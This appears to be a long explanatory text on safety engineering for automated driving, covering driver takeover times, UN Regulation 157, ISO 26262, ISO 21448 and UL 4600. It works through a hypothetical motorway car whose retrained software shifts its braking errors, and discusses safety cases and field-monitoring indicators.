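In a takeover, the driver looks up, understands the situation, chooses a response, moves their hands and feet to the controls, and then steers or brakes. Researchers use "takeover time" for different parts of this sequence. Some measure until the driver's hands reach the wheel or the driver presses a button. Liang and colleagues instead measure until the first deliberate input, which studies usually define as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%.

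The time drivers take to reach the controls changes little from one situation to another, probably because the movement is largely a reflex. A driver can grab the wheel at once without knowing why the car requested a takeover, and even the first deliberate input may be a mistake. Experiments commonly give drivers seven seconds to take over, but a 2013 study that Liang and colleagues cite found that drivers still had poor awareness of the situation with that much time.

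They therefore suggest dividing the time between the request and the system's limit, known as the time budget, into two parts:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to carry out a manoeuvre and stabilise the car. In the experiments they compared, the researchers' recommended budgets left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The total of about 8.7 seconds is not a safe minimum, since the experiments used different speeds, tasks and standards of success. A very early request can also be a problem, because drivers may see no reason for it and treat it as a false alarm. The review recommends adapting the budget to the driver and the road, but the system would then have to predict the takeover time before making the request. Signals that might reveal a driver's mental state, such as heart rate, are still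 unreliable in a moving car.

Looking at the road does not guarantee that a driver will respond to a hazard. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, 76 of whom supervised a highly reliable system for half an hour while following another car. The car in front then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the system did not avoid. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object even though they were looking at it. Some never put their hands on the wheel. Reminders to pay attention and instructions about the system's limits did not prevent these crashes, and requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference.

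These drivers apparently expected the car to handle the object. Everyone who crashed had high trust in the system. Under the guide values in ISO 26262, a 72% success rate falls in C3, the worst class, even though the drivers were supervising. The event was staged and followed half an hour of faultless driving, so the figure does not apply to every failure. But it shows that a manufacturer should not assume a better class just because drivers have their hands on the wheel.

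### The ten-second rule in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, which took effect in January 2021, was the first international regulation for a Level 3 system. It originally allowed automated lane keeping at up to 60 kilometres per hour on motorways and similar roads, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 in 2023. The car's request for the driver to take over is called a "transition demand", and the regulation sets out what the car must do before, during and after it.

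While the system is on, the car must check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over. To count as available, the driver must have shown at least two separate signs in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, deliberately moving the head or body, or using a control. If the car cannot confirm two signs, it must warn the driver. If the driver does not react suitably within 15 seconds of the warning, the car must issue a transition demand. These checks can detect a driver who has fallen asleep, but they do not require the driver to watch the road.

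For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it even if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, it must come as soon as the system detects the problem. The sequence is then as follows:

1. The car signals the demand and continues driving. It may slow down.
2. Within four seconds, it must make the warning more intense if the driver has not responded.
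3. If the driver still has not taken over, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. It may start sooner if the system or the vehicle has a severe failure.
4. The car switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally no harder than 4 metres per second squared. The driver can still take over during this time.

The hypothetical motorway car, moving at 110 kilometres per hour, travels about 306 metres in the ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared takes another 7.6 seconds and 117 metres. The system therefore has to drive competently for almost 18 seconds after it detects that the driver needs to take over. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment would have responded after the car had stopped.

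The ten seconds are the shortest wait before the automatic stop, and the regulation allows for the possibility that some drivers will not take over in that time. If a driver is too slow, the car stops, possibly in a motorway lane, which is dangerous but usually safer than moving with nobody driving. However, the system can demand a takeover only for a problem it recognises. This arrangement would not have helped in Williston, where the car never detected the lorry, and in Tempe the system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

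Drivers can override the system by steering without waiting for a demand to take over, but the input must exceed a threshold of force and duration so that an accidental knock does not switch the system off. In principle, a Level 3 system gives way to its user, but the regulation allows it to weaken or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. The driver's authority then depends on what the system perceives, which can change when its model is retrained.

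### When an update moves the errors

Drivers learn where a system fails and use that knowledge to decide when to step in. Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested what happens when an update makes this knowledge wrong. Participants worked through 150 rounds of a task with advice from an AI system and had to learn when to rely on it. After 75 rounds, the researchers replaced the model, which was 80% accurate, with one that was 85% accurate.

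The team of human and AI did better with the new model unless it made errors where the old one had been reliable. In that case the team did worse, even though the AI on its own had become more accurate. Participants had learned to trust the old model in those situations and kept trusting the new one there. They found it easier to learn where the AI failed when its errors were consistent and could be described by a few simple conditions.

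Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if the system still works in the cases where people have learned to rely on it. One way to measure this is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. Suppose the old model gets 800 of 1,000 cases right and the new one gets 850 of the same cases right. If the new model keeps all 800 and corrects 50 old errors, its compatibility is 100%. If it instead corrects all 200 old errors but makes 150 new ones, it keeps only 650 of the original 800, and its compatibility is about 81%. The new model's accuracy is 85% either way, so a maker that compares only accuracy would not notice the difference.

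This matters for fleet learning because Bansal and colleagues found that training on more data can improve accuracy while leaving compatibility surprisingly low. They proposed a training method that penalises new errors more heavily than old ones, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. A follow-up, *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), adapts this penalty to individual users, but its results were very uneven. One variant improved the trade-off by about 72% for one group in the data and worsened it by about 21% for another. A carmaker that sends every car the same model cannot tailor it to each driver and would have to decide whose habits to preserve.

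This research did not involve driving. The participants saw errors often enough to learn the pattern, while a motorist may see a serious one only once in several years. Some drivers may therefore have no accurate understanding of the old system that an update could disrupt. Others do learn a specific fault, as the Mountain View driver had. Neither Eriksson and Stanton nor Victor and colleagues changed the driving software partway through their studies, so their results do not show how large the effect would be in a car.

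A maker could test directly whether old habits delay drivers' responses. One group of drivers would get used to version 12 of the motorway car's software and then switch to version 13, while another group would use version 13 throughout. Both would then face a situation that version 12 handled well and version 13 does not. If the first group responded later, old habits would explain the difference. A third group could receive an explanation of the change, although the test-track results cast doubt on whether that would be enough.

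Updates can also change the rules for the driver, as Tesla's new warnings did in 2016. For a car with type approval, separate UN rules on software updates determine whether the maker needs to get that approval extended. To find out whether the old takeover evidence still applies, an engineer would have to check where the new version makes new errors and how much warning it gives.

### Whether to keep a human backstop

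The evidence supports keeping a person who can intervene. The Mountain View driver had prevented the same crash on earlier trips, and 55 of the 76 drivers on the test track avoided the object. People can notice things that the sensors miss, so they may not make the same errors as the system. The Tempe driver's quick response to an alert also suggests that a clear request can regain the attention of someone who has stopped watching.

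Driver monitoring can make human takeover more reliable if it measures the right thing and its findings are acted on. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes would detect a long look at a phone, which a steering wheel sensor can miss. The car in Tempe already had a camera, and regular reviews of its recordings could have revealed the driver's habit before the crash. But a camera cannot show whether a driver who is looking at an obstacle expects the car to brake for it.

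People tend to pay less attention as the system improves, which is the argument against relying on them to take over. A better system can still be safer overall. Suppose that a driver has to take over to prevent a crash once every 100,000 kilometres and succeeds 70% of the time. The car then crashes about once every 333,000 kilometres. If an update makes these situations ten times rarer but the driver's success rate falls to 40%, the car crashes about once every 1.7 million kilometres, or one-fifth as often.

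It is dangerous to count on drivers taking over successfully more often than they do. If the maker had assumed that drivers would still succeed 90% of the time, it would have predicted one crash every 10 million kilometres, and the actual rate would be six times as high. A maker can avoid much of this error by keeping the override but relying on it for little of the car's safety, so the car must be able to reach a safe stop when nobody responds.

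## 2019 to 2022: SOTIF covers hazards without a malfunction

A car can make a safe stop only if its software detects the need for one. The cameras, computer and brakes may all work as designed while the perception model, which identifies what is on the road, misses a pedestrian in dark clothing. ISO 26262 excludes hazards like this, which arise without a malfunction.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains why engineers cannot treat a missed detection as just another fault. The paper describes the methods behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour. Under ISO 26262, engineers should resolve every error they identify. But if a system must detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre, intensive testing will always turn up cases in which current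 technology fails. Developers can make these failures rarer but cannot eliminate them, so they have to decide how many are acceptable.

ISO 26262 also assumes that the specification itself is safe. If nobody wrote a requirement to slow down for potholes, a car that hits one at full speed still meets its specification.

### From specification to standard

The need for a second approach emerged while ISO was revising ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018, according to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021). ISO then published *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) as a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full standard. It was intended mainly for emergency braking and for driver assistance at Levels 1 and 2, and it gave no guidance for the period after release. To claim compliance, a company had to list the document's objectives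 and argue that it had met them, but the rest of the document was advisory.

A draft of the full standard went to a ballot in early 2021, and ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448) in June 2022. It covers Levels 1 to 5 and has a new clause on what makers must do once customers are using the system. It also applies to remote assistance that could lead to a safety hazard. The introduction describes the problem as particularly relevant to machine learning.

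The standard defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". An insufficiency can be a gap in the specification, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign, or a limit on performance, such as a sensor's short range. A triggering condition is anything in the driving situation that exposes the insufficiency. In an example from ISO (2022), an emergency braking system brakes because it mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. The insufficiency is the system's poor recognition, and the triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the mistake.

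In version 12 of the hypothetical motorway car, the bridge's shadow is the triggering condition, and the network's inability to tell a shadow from an obstacle is the insufficiency. The hazardous behaviour is the unwanted braking, which causes harm only if another vehicle is close behind and nobody reacts in time.

### The four areas

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them:

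| Area | Kind of scenario | Example for version 12 | What engineers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | The car ahead brakes gently in daylight | Keep it as a test for later versions |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | The car brakes for a bridge's shadow | Reduce the risk and verify the result |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | The car mishandles something nobody has thought of | Search for it and estimate the remaining risk |
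| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | The car copes with something nobody has thought of | Nothing, until someone discovers it |

The aim is to shrink Areas 2 and 3. Finding a hazard moves it from Area 3 to Area 2, and reducing its risk moves it from Area 2 to Area 1. Engineers can improve the system, restrict where or how it operates, or hand control to the driver. In a worked example by Werling and colleagues, a car in a traffic jam brakes too late when someone cuts in from the next lane. Lowering the system's overall top speed would make it much less useful, so the engineers limit how much faster the car may go than the traffic beside it.

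Nobody can list the scenarios in Area 3, so engineers estimate their combined risk. They first set an acceptance criterion, such as causing no more rear-end collisions per kilometre than human drivers do. They then choose a validation target, a test result that would show that the system meets the criterion. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, take the standard's example of emergency braking and give the distance a car must drive without a single hazardous event:

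test distance = −ln(α) ÷ acceptable rate of events

Here α is the highest acceptable probability that an unsafe system passes by luck. If α is 5%, the distance is about three times the average distance allowed between events.

Suppose the criterion for the motorway car is one rear-end collision per million kilometres. If every unwanted braking counted as a collision, the test would take three million kilometres. Now suppose another vehicle is close behind only 20% of the time, and people fail to prevent the collision in 25% of those cases. Only one unwanted braking in 20 then causes a collision, so the car can brake unnecessarily once every 50,000 kilometres and still meet the criterion, and the test takes about 150,000 kilometres. If people fail in 50% of those cases, the test distance doubles to 300,000 kilometres. The required distance therefore depends on an estimate of how people react,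 which a new model can change.

The distance driven in testing is informative only if the test routes resemble those that customers drive. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that even then, there may be so many rare triggering conditions that finding enough of them before release would be too expensive.

Werling and colleagues add that, for Level 3 and above, the standard is vague about how to turn a target for the whole car into targets for its components. They show how a good design can reduce the testing needed. In their example, three sensors each observe 1,000 pedestrians and miss zero, one and two respectively. If the car brakes whenever at least two sensors detect a pedestrian, its estimated failure rate is about one in 91,000. Testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate. The reduction depends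 on the sensors failing independently, which is doubtful if their networks learned from the same incomplete data.

### Human reaction and misuse

As soon as engineers identify a hazardous behaviour, they rate how severe the harm could be and how well people could react to control the situation. They may set the behaviour aside only if each hazard it creates is either harmless or controllable in general. Otherwise they need an acceptance criterion, even if the situation is rare.

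ISO 26262, by contrast, assigns a lower risk rating to hazards that arise only in rare situations. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at Qualcomm (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that this leads companies to overlook some perception components. Their example is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception software mistakes an ordinary road beside a motorway for the motorway itself and offers the feature. The driver accepts, and the car later leaves its lane and hits something.

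Abbaspour and colleagues rate this event S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. The total of six is too low for an ASIL, so ISO 26262 requires only ordinary quality management. ISO 21448 requires an assessment of the remaining risk for the same severity and controllability ratings. One remedy they propose is to confirm the car's location with several kinds of sensor and alert the driver when confidence falls below a threshold.

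The example is constructed, and Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk is too high, so it does not show how often such components cause crashes. It does show that a low grade under ISO 26262 is no reason to skip the SOTIF analysis. Werling and colleagues reach a similar result for lane keeping. A moderate drift that the driver can probably correct may need no ASIL, but ISO 21448 can still lead to a target such as one failure per 1,000 hours. A company that only briefly checks low-graded components after retraining could miss such a hazard.

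The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the maker did not intend but could have expected. Direct misuse can trigger the hazardous behaviour. For example, a driver might switch on a motorway system in a city, where it does not react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse, such as falling asleep while supervising a Level 2 system, makes people less able to control a hazard or makes the injuries worse. The standard does not cover deliberate deception, and the draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021) gives the example of a fake hand that fools the steering wheel sensor.

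The 2021 draft defined a functional insufficiency by the hazardous behaviour it led to. The final standard added the inability to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, foreseeable indirect misuse. If a driver-monitoring camera fails to notice a sleeping driver, the maker has to analyse that weakness much as it would a failure to detect a pedestrian. The Williston crash fits this definition well because it exposed limits in both the car's perception of a crossing lorry and its monitoring of a driver who touched the wheel without watching the road.

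ISO attributes some misuse to overconfidence in the system. It also lists mode confusion, in which a driver believes the system is on when it is off, so that for a moment nobody is driving. According to the standard, a system's intended behaviour can be reasonably safe and still differ from what the driver expects, as it did for the test-track drivers who watched an obstacle and waited for the car to brake.

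Little research addresses these problems. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) covers 51 papers from 2018 to 2023, selected from 1,014 search results. It identifies limited attention to human factors as one of two main gaps, because researchers do not yet know how to include driver behaviour effectively in SOTIF methods. The review may have missed relevant work because it did not search some large databases, such as Scopus.

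### Monitoring after release

ISO 21448 requires the maker to set up field monitoring, including checks on whether the risk estimate made at release was accurate. If the maker expected one unwanted braking per 50,000 kilometres and the fleet records one per 20,000, the estimate was too low, even if nobody has been hurt. UL 4600, a standard for automated vehicles, uses safety performance indicators for a similar purpose.

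When monitoring reveals a problem, engineers look for the triggering condition and the insufficiency behind it, compare the risk with the acceptance criterion, and change or restrict the system if necessary. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes this as cycling the issue back into the SOTIF process. The changed system then needs its own verification and validation.

Werling and colleagues give the example of a team that works around the clock to analyse every stop a car makes because it cannot safely continue. If unexpected stops cluster on one stretch of road, the maker must immediately switch the system off there, under criteria set in advance. Werling and colleagues report that BMW's system is operating within expected norms, but publish no figures. Monitoring is also a legal duty for such systems under UN Regulation 157.

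An unchanged model can become outdated as the world changes. *Organization of machine learning based product development* (2019) recommends monitoring to detect outdated models, for example by flagging inputs unlike the training data. It also recommends linking monitoring closely to change management, with a plan for who processes which data and how often. In fleet learning, the data that reveal a hazard may then also become training data for the next version.

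### Version 13 and the four areas

The motorway car braked for bridge shadows, and when its drivers cancelled the braking, they moved that scenario into Area 2, which covers known hazardous scenarios. Retraining moved it to Area 1, which covers known scenarios that are not hazardous, once version 13 had passed tests on recorded shadows.

The scenario with the broken-down dark lorry under a bridge moves between areas differently. Version 12 braked for the lorry in time, perhaps only because it braked for almost anything dark under a bridge. Nobody had tested this, so the scenario was in Area 4. Version 13 brakes too late, which moves the scenario to Area 3 without anyone noticing. If the test catalogue had included the lorry, the scenario would have started in Area 1, and a routine test of version 13 would have moved it to Area 2.

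The "not hazardous" label therefore applies only to the version the engineers tested. They can rerun every Area 1 scenario on a new model, but they have no list of the Area 4 scenarios that the old model handled well.

There is a familiar trade-off between false and late braking. In the BMW example, the car reacts only after a sensor detection has persisted. This delays emergency braking, but Werling and colleagues consider it indispensable for keeping false braking rare.

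Field monitoring would probably detect the new error more slowly than the old one. Unwanted braking happens often and drivers signal it by pressing the accelerator, whereas late braking for a stationary lorry is rare and a Level 3 driver who is reading may give no signal. The maker could look for unusually hard braking, but the first clear record might be a crash. The smoother ride may also make drivers more confident in the system at the same time as its errors become more serious.

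### When a new model needs a new release decision

Before the first release, reviewers examine the results of all the SOTIF work, and the maker has to argue that the system is acceptably safe. This argument is the basis for recommending release. It is less clear whether a retrained model has to go through the same step.

ISO defines a "functional modification" as a change to the functional specification. Retraining often leaves the specification unchanged, since version 13 is still supposed to brake for obstacles and ignore shadows. A maker would have a weak case for claiming on this basis that it has not modified the function, because performance insufficiencies also count, and these depend on the network's weights. But neither the standard's definitions nor the clause-by-clause summary by Betschinske and colleagues gives a threshold for a new release decision, such as a share of changed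 outputs or an amount of new training data.

After release, the SOTIF process restarts when someone finds a safety problem. If a maker retrains a model only to make the ride more comfortable, there may be no such problem, and the maker would have to rely on the change procedure in ISO 26262. The other main gap Patel and colleagues identify is the lack of unified criteria for evaluating SOTIF measures. Two companies could therefore reach different decisions about the same update.

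The statistics support a strict approach. If a hazardous event occurs during the validation drive, the system fails, and Betschinske and colleagues rule out extending the test until the results improve. If the event could be severe, the maker has to modify the system and start a new test. If a modification before release requires a new test, a maker needs a good reason to count version 12's kilometres towards version 13. Repeating the 150,000-kilometre test within the six-week release cycle would take 20 cars, each driving about 180 kilometres a day, and one unwanted braking, even on the last day, would fail the version.

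A maker could write the missing rule itself, requiring a new release decision whenever a new model performs worse in any Area 1 scenario or gives drivers less time to take over. The rule would stop version 13 only if the maker's tests already included a dark lorry under a bridge.

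## 2020 to 2023: UL 4600 plans for no human driver

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both let a maker count on people reacting to a hazard in time. UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous vehicles, does not allow this for normal driving. Underwriters Laboratories, a non-profit organisation that writes safety standards, published it in April 2020. The project began at an event in April 2018, a month after the Tempe crash, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, was the lead technical contributor.

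A second edition came out in March 2022, and a third, which added trucks, in March 2023. UL had expected to revise the standard about once a year, but the American National Standards Institute still lists the third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), as the most recent.

### What the standard leaves out

UL 4600 covers cars that operate "without human supervision and without expectation of human intervention". The maker can't claim any safety credit for a person who drives, supervises or takes over. If the perception model misses a lorry, the maker has to show that another part of the system prevents the crash, or that such misses are rare enough.

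Part of UL 4600 still applies to a Level 3 car. In an example from UL (2023), a car hands control to a qualified driver after a ten-second warning. The standard covers a car that gives less warning than that, or whose brake pedal stays disabled when the driver tries to take over, but not whether ten seconds is enough or whether the driver is alert and in the right position to drive. The maker of the Level 3 motorway car would need other evidence on those points, such as driver tests, and UL 4600 does not cover whether that evidence still holds after retraining.

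UL 4600 also excludes road tests of prototypes to the extent that their safety depends on a supervising driver, so it does not cover the kind of supervision that failed in the earlier Tempe crash.

### The people a driverless car still depends on

A car without a driver still depends on maintenance staff, inspectors and cargo handlers, and its passengers and other road users can create or reduce risk. The maker has to identify what it relies on these people to do, such as noticing a damaged sensor during an inspection. The standard does not cover how to make sure they do it. Licences and training count only as far as they provide objective evidence of ability.

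UL 4600 covers how the car responds to a remote driver's commands, but not whether a person can drive it safely from a distance. The "item" under assessment can include infrastructure, support services and a route planner in the cloud. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) give an example of why the boundary has to be this wide. A group of robotaxis came to a standstill, reportedly because a concert on another street had overloaded the mobile phone network.

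The second edition of UL 4600 gave passengers an override. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) lists a new requirement for "unconditional on demand and safe egress" by an authorised operator or occupant. Passengers don't have to give a reason for getting out. At 110 kilometres per hour the car can't let anyone out immediately, so in practice the passenger is ordering the system to end the trip by driving somewhere safe and stopping.

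The third edition added requirements for what happens after a crash (UL Solutions, *UL 4600 Edition 3 Updates Incorporate Autonomous Trucking*, 2023). They cover hazards such as crashed vehicles left in unsafe positions and functions that switch on unexpectedly (UL Standards & Engagement, *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders*, 2023). Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that hit a pedestrian, stopped, lost track of the person and then pulled over, dragging the pedestrian underneath. Pulling over is normally a good fallback, so a maker needs to argue separately that the car will stay where it is when someone may be under it.

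### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case under UL 4600 consists of claims, arguments and evidence. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), of the safety company Edge Case Research, explain these as answers to three questions: "What does safe mean?" (claims), "Why do we think it's safe?" (arguments) and "Where's the data?" (evidence). Engineers break the top claim into narrower claims until they can support each one with test results, analyses or records.

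Most of UL 4600 consists of things for engineers to consider. Each clause states a requirement, followed by a list of "prompt elements". *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) lists the labels that prompt elements can have: mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended or pitfall. The topics include lightning striking a moving car and pieces of black tyre tread lying on a freshly paved black road. The lists are not exhaustive, and engineers are expected to add whatever else matters for their vehicle.

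A maker can leave a difficult condition out of the operational design domain (ODD), but must then argue that leaving it out is safe. In one of UL's examples, the ODD excludes snow. Snow may still fall unexpectedly during a trip, so the maker argues that the car can stop in its lane despite it. The maker also has to show that snow is rare enough in that area for the occasional stop in a lane to be an acceptable risk.

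A small safety case for a driverless version of the motorway car could look like the one below. Its top claim is that the unsupervised car causes at most one injury crash per 100 million kilometres on dry or slightly wet motorways.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The car drives only in suitable weather | It checks the forecast before each trip, and if heavy rain arrives anyway, it slows down and stops on the hard shoulder | Weather records and test stops in heavy rain |
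| It brakes in time for a stationary vehicle | It needs about 132 metres to stop, and the network detects vehicles at 150 metres or more | Rates of missed and false detections, and track tests that include a dark lorry under a bridge |
| It reaches a safe stop after a fault | A second computer with its own camera can steer to the hard shoulder | Repeated tests in which engineers cause faults on purpose |
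| Passengers can end the trip and get out safely | A button starts the same manoeuvre, and the doors open once the car has stopped away from traffic | Tests with passengers |
| The other claims stay true after an update | Engineers analyse each new model and repeat the affected tests before release | The analysis and test results for that version |

The 132 metres are 117 metres of braking at 4 metres per second squared, plus 15 metres travelled while the network takes half a second to confirm the detection. A reviewer could object that the car may not see 150 metres ahead on a bend. The maker would then have to lower the speed on bends or show that the car can brake harder. The reviewer could also ask how the engineers chose the vehicles for the track tests. UL 4600 itself requires evidence about detection errors. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for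 Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the draft that went to a vote required at least the rates of missed objects and false detections.

The top claim covers total risk. Koopman and Widen point out that carmakers usually analyse one hazard at a time and that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add up the results. UL 4600 highly recommends doing so. Suppose the motorway car has 50 hazards, each causing one injury crash per billion kilometres. Each is well within the limit, but together they cause one crash per 20 million kilometres, five times the rate the top claim allows. Unlike ISO 26262, UL 4600 also counts damage to property and the environment as a loss.

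### Safety performance indicators

A safety case can be wrong because its authors overlooked something or because the world has changed. UL 4600 therefore requires safety performance indicators (SPIs), which use measurements to check whether the safety case's claims still hold. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a metric with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. The third edition of UL 4600 adopted this definition. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the safety case needs correcting, even if nobody has been hurt.

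An ordinary performance measure lacks the threshold or the link to a claim. How smoothly a car takes corners matters to passengers, for example, but may have little to do with crashes. The SPIs in Koopman (2021) include how often a car comes too close to pedestrians, how long it follows other cars too closely, and how often several sensors fail together.

For the motorway car's claim about stationary vehicles, the maker could count how often the car brakes for one harder than 6 metres per second squared, which suggests that it noticed the vehicle late. Suppose the threshold is one such event per million kilometres, and the fleet has 1,000 cars that each drive 500 kilometres a day. The maker replaces version 12 with version 13 after six weeks and looks at the records eight days later:

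| Software | Distance | Hard-braking events | Events per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 12, six weeks | 21 million km | 8 | 0.38 |
| Version 13, eight days | 4 million km | 9 | 2.25 |
| Both together | 25 million km | 17 | 0.68 |

If version 13's true rate were exactly one per million, the chance of nine or more events in eight days would be only about 2%. The maker should therefore treat the claim as false for version 13. The combined rate is below the threshold, so the maker would miss the problem if it looked only at that rate. Ratiu and colleagues note that UL 4600 requires makers to record the configuration each SPI measurement comes from, which prevents this mistake.

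Crashes would reveal the problem much more slowly. This fleet takes 200 days to drive 100 million kilometres, the distance in which the top claim allows one injury crash. A version that just meets that limit still has a 19% chance of at least one injury crash in its six weeks on the road. Koopman and Kane therefore recommend checking the whole fleet's history to see whether a crash is part of a trend. Crash counts are lagging indicators, which record harm after it has happened, and UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. Hard braking is a leading indicator because it can give a warning before anyone is hurt.

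When an SPI crosses its threshold, the maker looks for the cause and decides how to respond. Ratiu and colleagues list responses such as lowering the cars' speed, keeping them out of certain areas, retraining the model and, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. The larger the fleet, the less time the maker has, because more cars are exposed to the problem.

An SPI can also stay below its threshold while the claim is false. If version 13 fails to detect a lorry, the car hits it without braking, and the hard-braking count does not change. In the Level 3 car, a driver might have braked and left a record, but a driverless car has nobody to do this. Ratiu and colleagues, most of whom work at Volkswagen companies, propose "meta-SPIs" to find such gaps. One would flag any serious loss that no lower-level SPI had predicted, and another would flag new violations that arrive before engineers have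 finished analysing earlier ones. They had not validated the idea when they published it.

### Updates and learning

UL 4600 is more explicit about updates than ISO 21448. Ratiu and colleagues cite a clause that requires makers to reduce the risks of software updates and to consider, as part of the impact analysis, whether the SPIs need to change. For example, if version 13 never brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared, an SPI that counts braking above 6 will always read zero. UL Solutions, a company that assesses vehicles against the standard, says the safety case must justify the testing for the first vehicle "and each software update". There is no fixed test distance, and a small update may need little new driving, but the maker has to justify that.

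The scope also covers errors and bias in the training data, as well as changes in the environment, such as new kinds of vehicle on the road. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warned that each software update, which may come every week, could invalidate earlier experience.

UL 4600's scope neither permits nor forbids in-vehicle learning, and the standard does not prescribe technology, so a maker could try to make a case for it. This would be difficult because each car would gradually become its own version. A car that drives 500 kilometres a day needs almost five and a half years to cover a million kilometres, so the maker could not use the hard-braking SPI to check each car's model separately in any useful time.

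A more promising argument would use a safety envelope, like the one Salay and colleagues suggested, to keep the learning from affecting anything the safety case depends on. For example, the motorway car could learn how gently a passenger likes it to accelerate, within fixed limits on speed and following distance. If the obstacle-detection network could also change itself, the maker would have to show that every model it might become is acceptably safe, or test each change before using it. With fleet learning, the maker can test one new model for all the cars.

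### A standard without a pass mark

A common criticism is that a maker can satisfy UL 4600 without meeting any particular level of safety. UL Standards & Engagement, which now publishes the standard, states that UL 4600 sets neither pass/fail criteria nor acceptable levels of risk. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that the definition of "safe" leaves much for the writer of the safety case to decide. The maker of the motorway car could allow one injury crash per 10 million kilometres instead of one per 100 million, and its safety case could be just as complete.

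Koopman defended UL 4600 in Mobility Engineering by saying "We're standardizing the safety case", rather than the product. The industry had not agreed on a technology or a way of testing it, so makers needed freedom in design, but not in how they explained why the design was safe. This is a good reason not to prescribe a particular sensor, but a weaker one for leaving out a limit on risk, which regulators could set without choosing a technology.

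ISO/TS 5083, a specification for designing and validating automated driving systems, can supply some of what UL 4600 lacks. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) combines the two. UL 4600 provides the structure of claims, arguments and evidence, and ISO/TS 5083 adds risk criteria and measures for validation and monitoring after release. For the motorway car, engineers could use ISO/TS 5083 to justify the limit of one crash per 100 million kilometres and UL 4600 to organise the argument that the car meets it, though the maker would still have to write that argument.

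### Who checks the safety case

UL 4600 requires a self-assessment by the development team and an independent assessment. The independent assessor may be an employee of the maker, although Koopman encourages companies to use an outside firm. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while the self-assessment examines the technical substance. The maker gets no public certificate, and Koopman said that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". The assessment report states how far the maker has met the requirements but does not reveal the contents of the safety case, which the maker need not publish.

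An assessor who is an employee may find it hard to refuse approval. In *Independence and Safety*, Koopman imagines an assessor whose boss, the head of engineering, will get a large bonus if the release is on time and threatens to fire anyone who refuses to approve it. To protect against such pressure, UL 4600 requires assessors to disclose conflicts of interest and the basis for their technical competence, to have had no part in developing the product, and to have a sufficiently independent chain of management. For life-critical systems, an external body must accredit their independence. Koopman adds that an assessment has limited value if managers can ignore a negative result, and recommends making approval a condition of release.

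These protections make an honest assessment more likely, but outsiders still have to trust that it took place and that the assessor was competent. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) concludes that systematic ways of evaluating safety cases for automated vehicles "remain underdeveloped". It proposes a three-stage method that includes comparing the arguments with safety cases that experts have already reviewed.

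Safety cases are also debated in other industries. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) warns that companies that treat safety cases as paperwork tend to write them after the fact and look for evidence to support a decision already made. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept confirmation bias as a credible concern, but reject the claim that companies only ever write safety cases at the end of development. Wilkinson argued that a well-known critique by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson did not show that safety cases do not work, and that North Sea oil and gas data did not support her conclusion. SPIs offer some protection against confirmation bias because they can prove a claim false after release, but the maker still chooses the metrics and thresholds.

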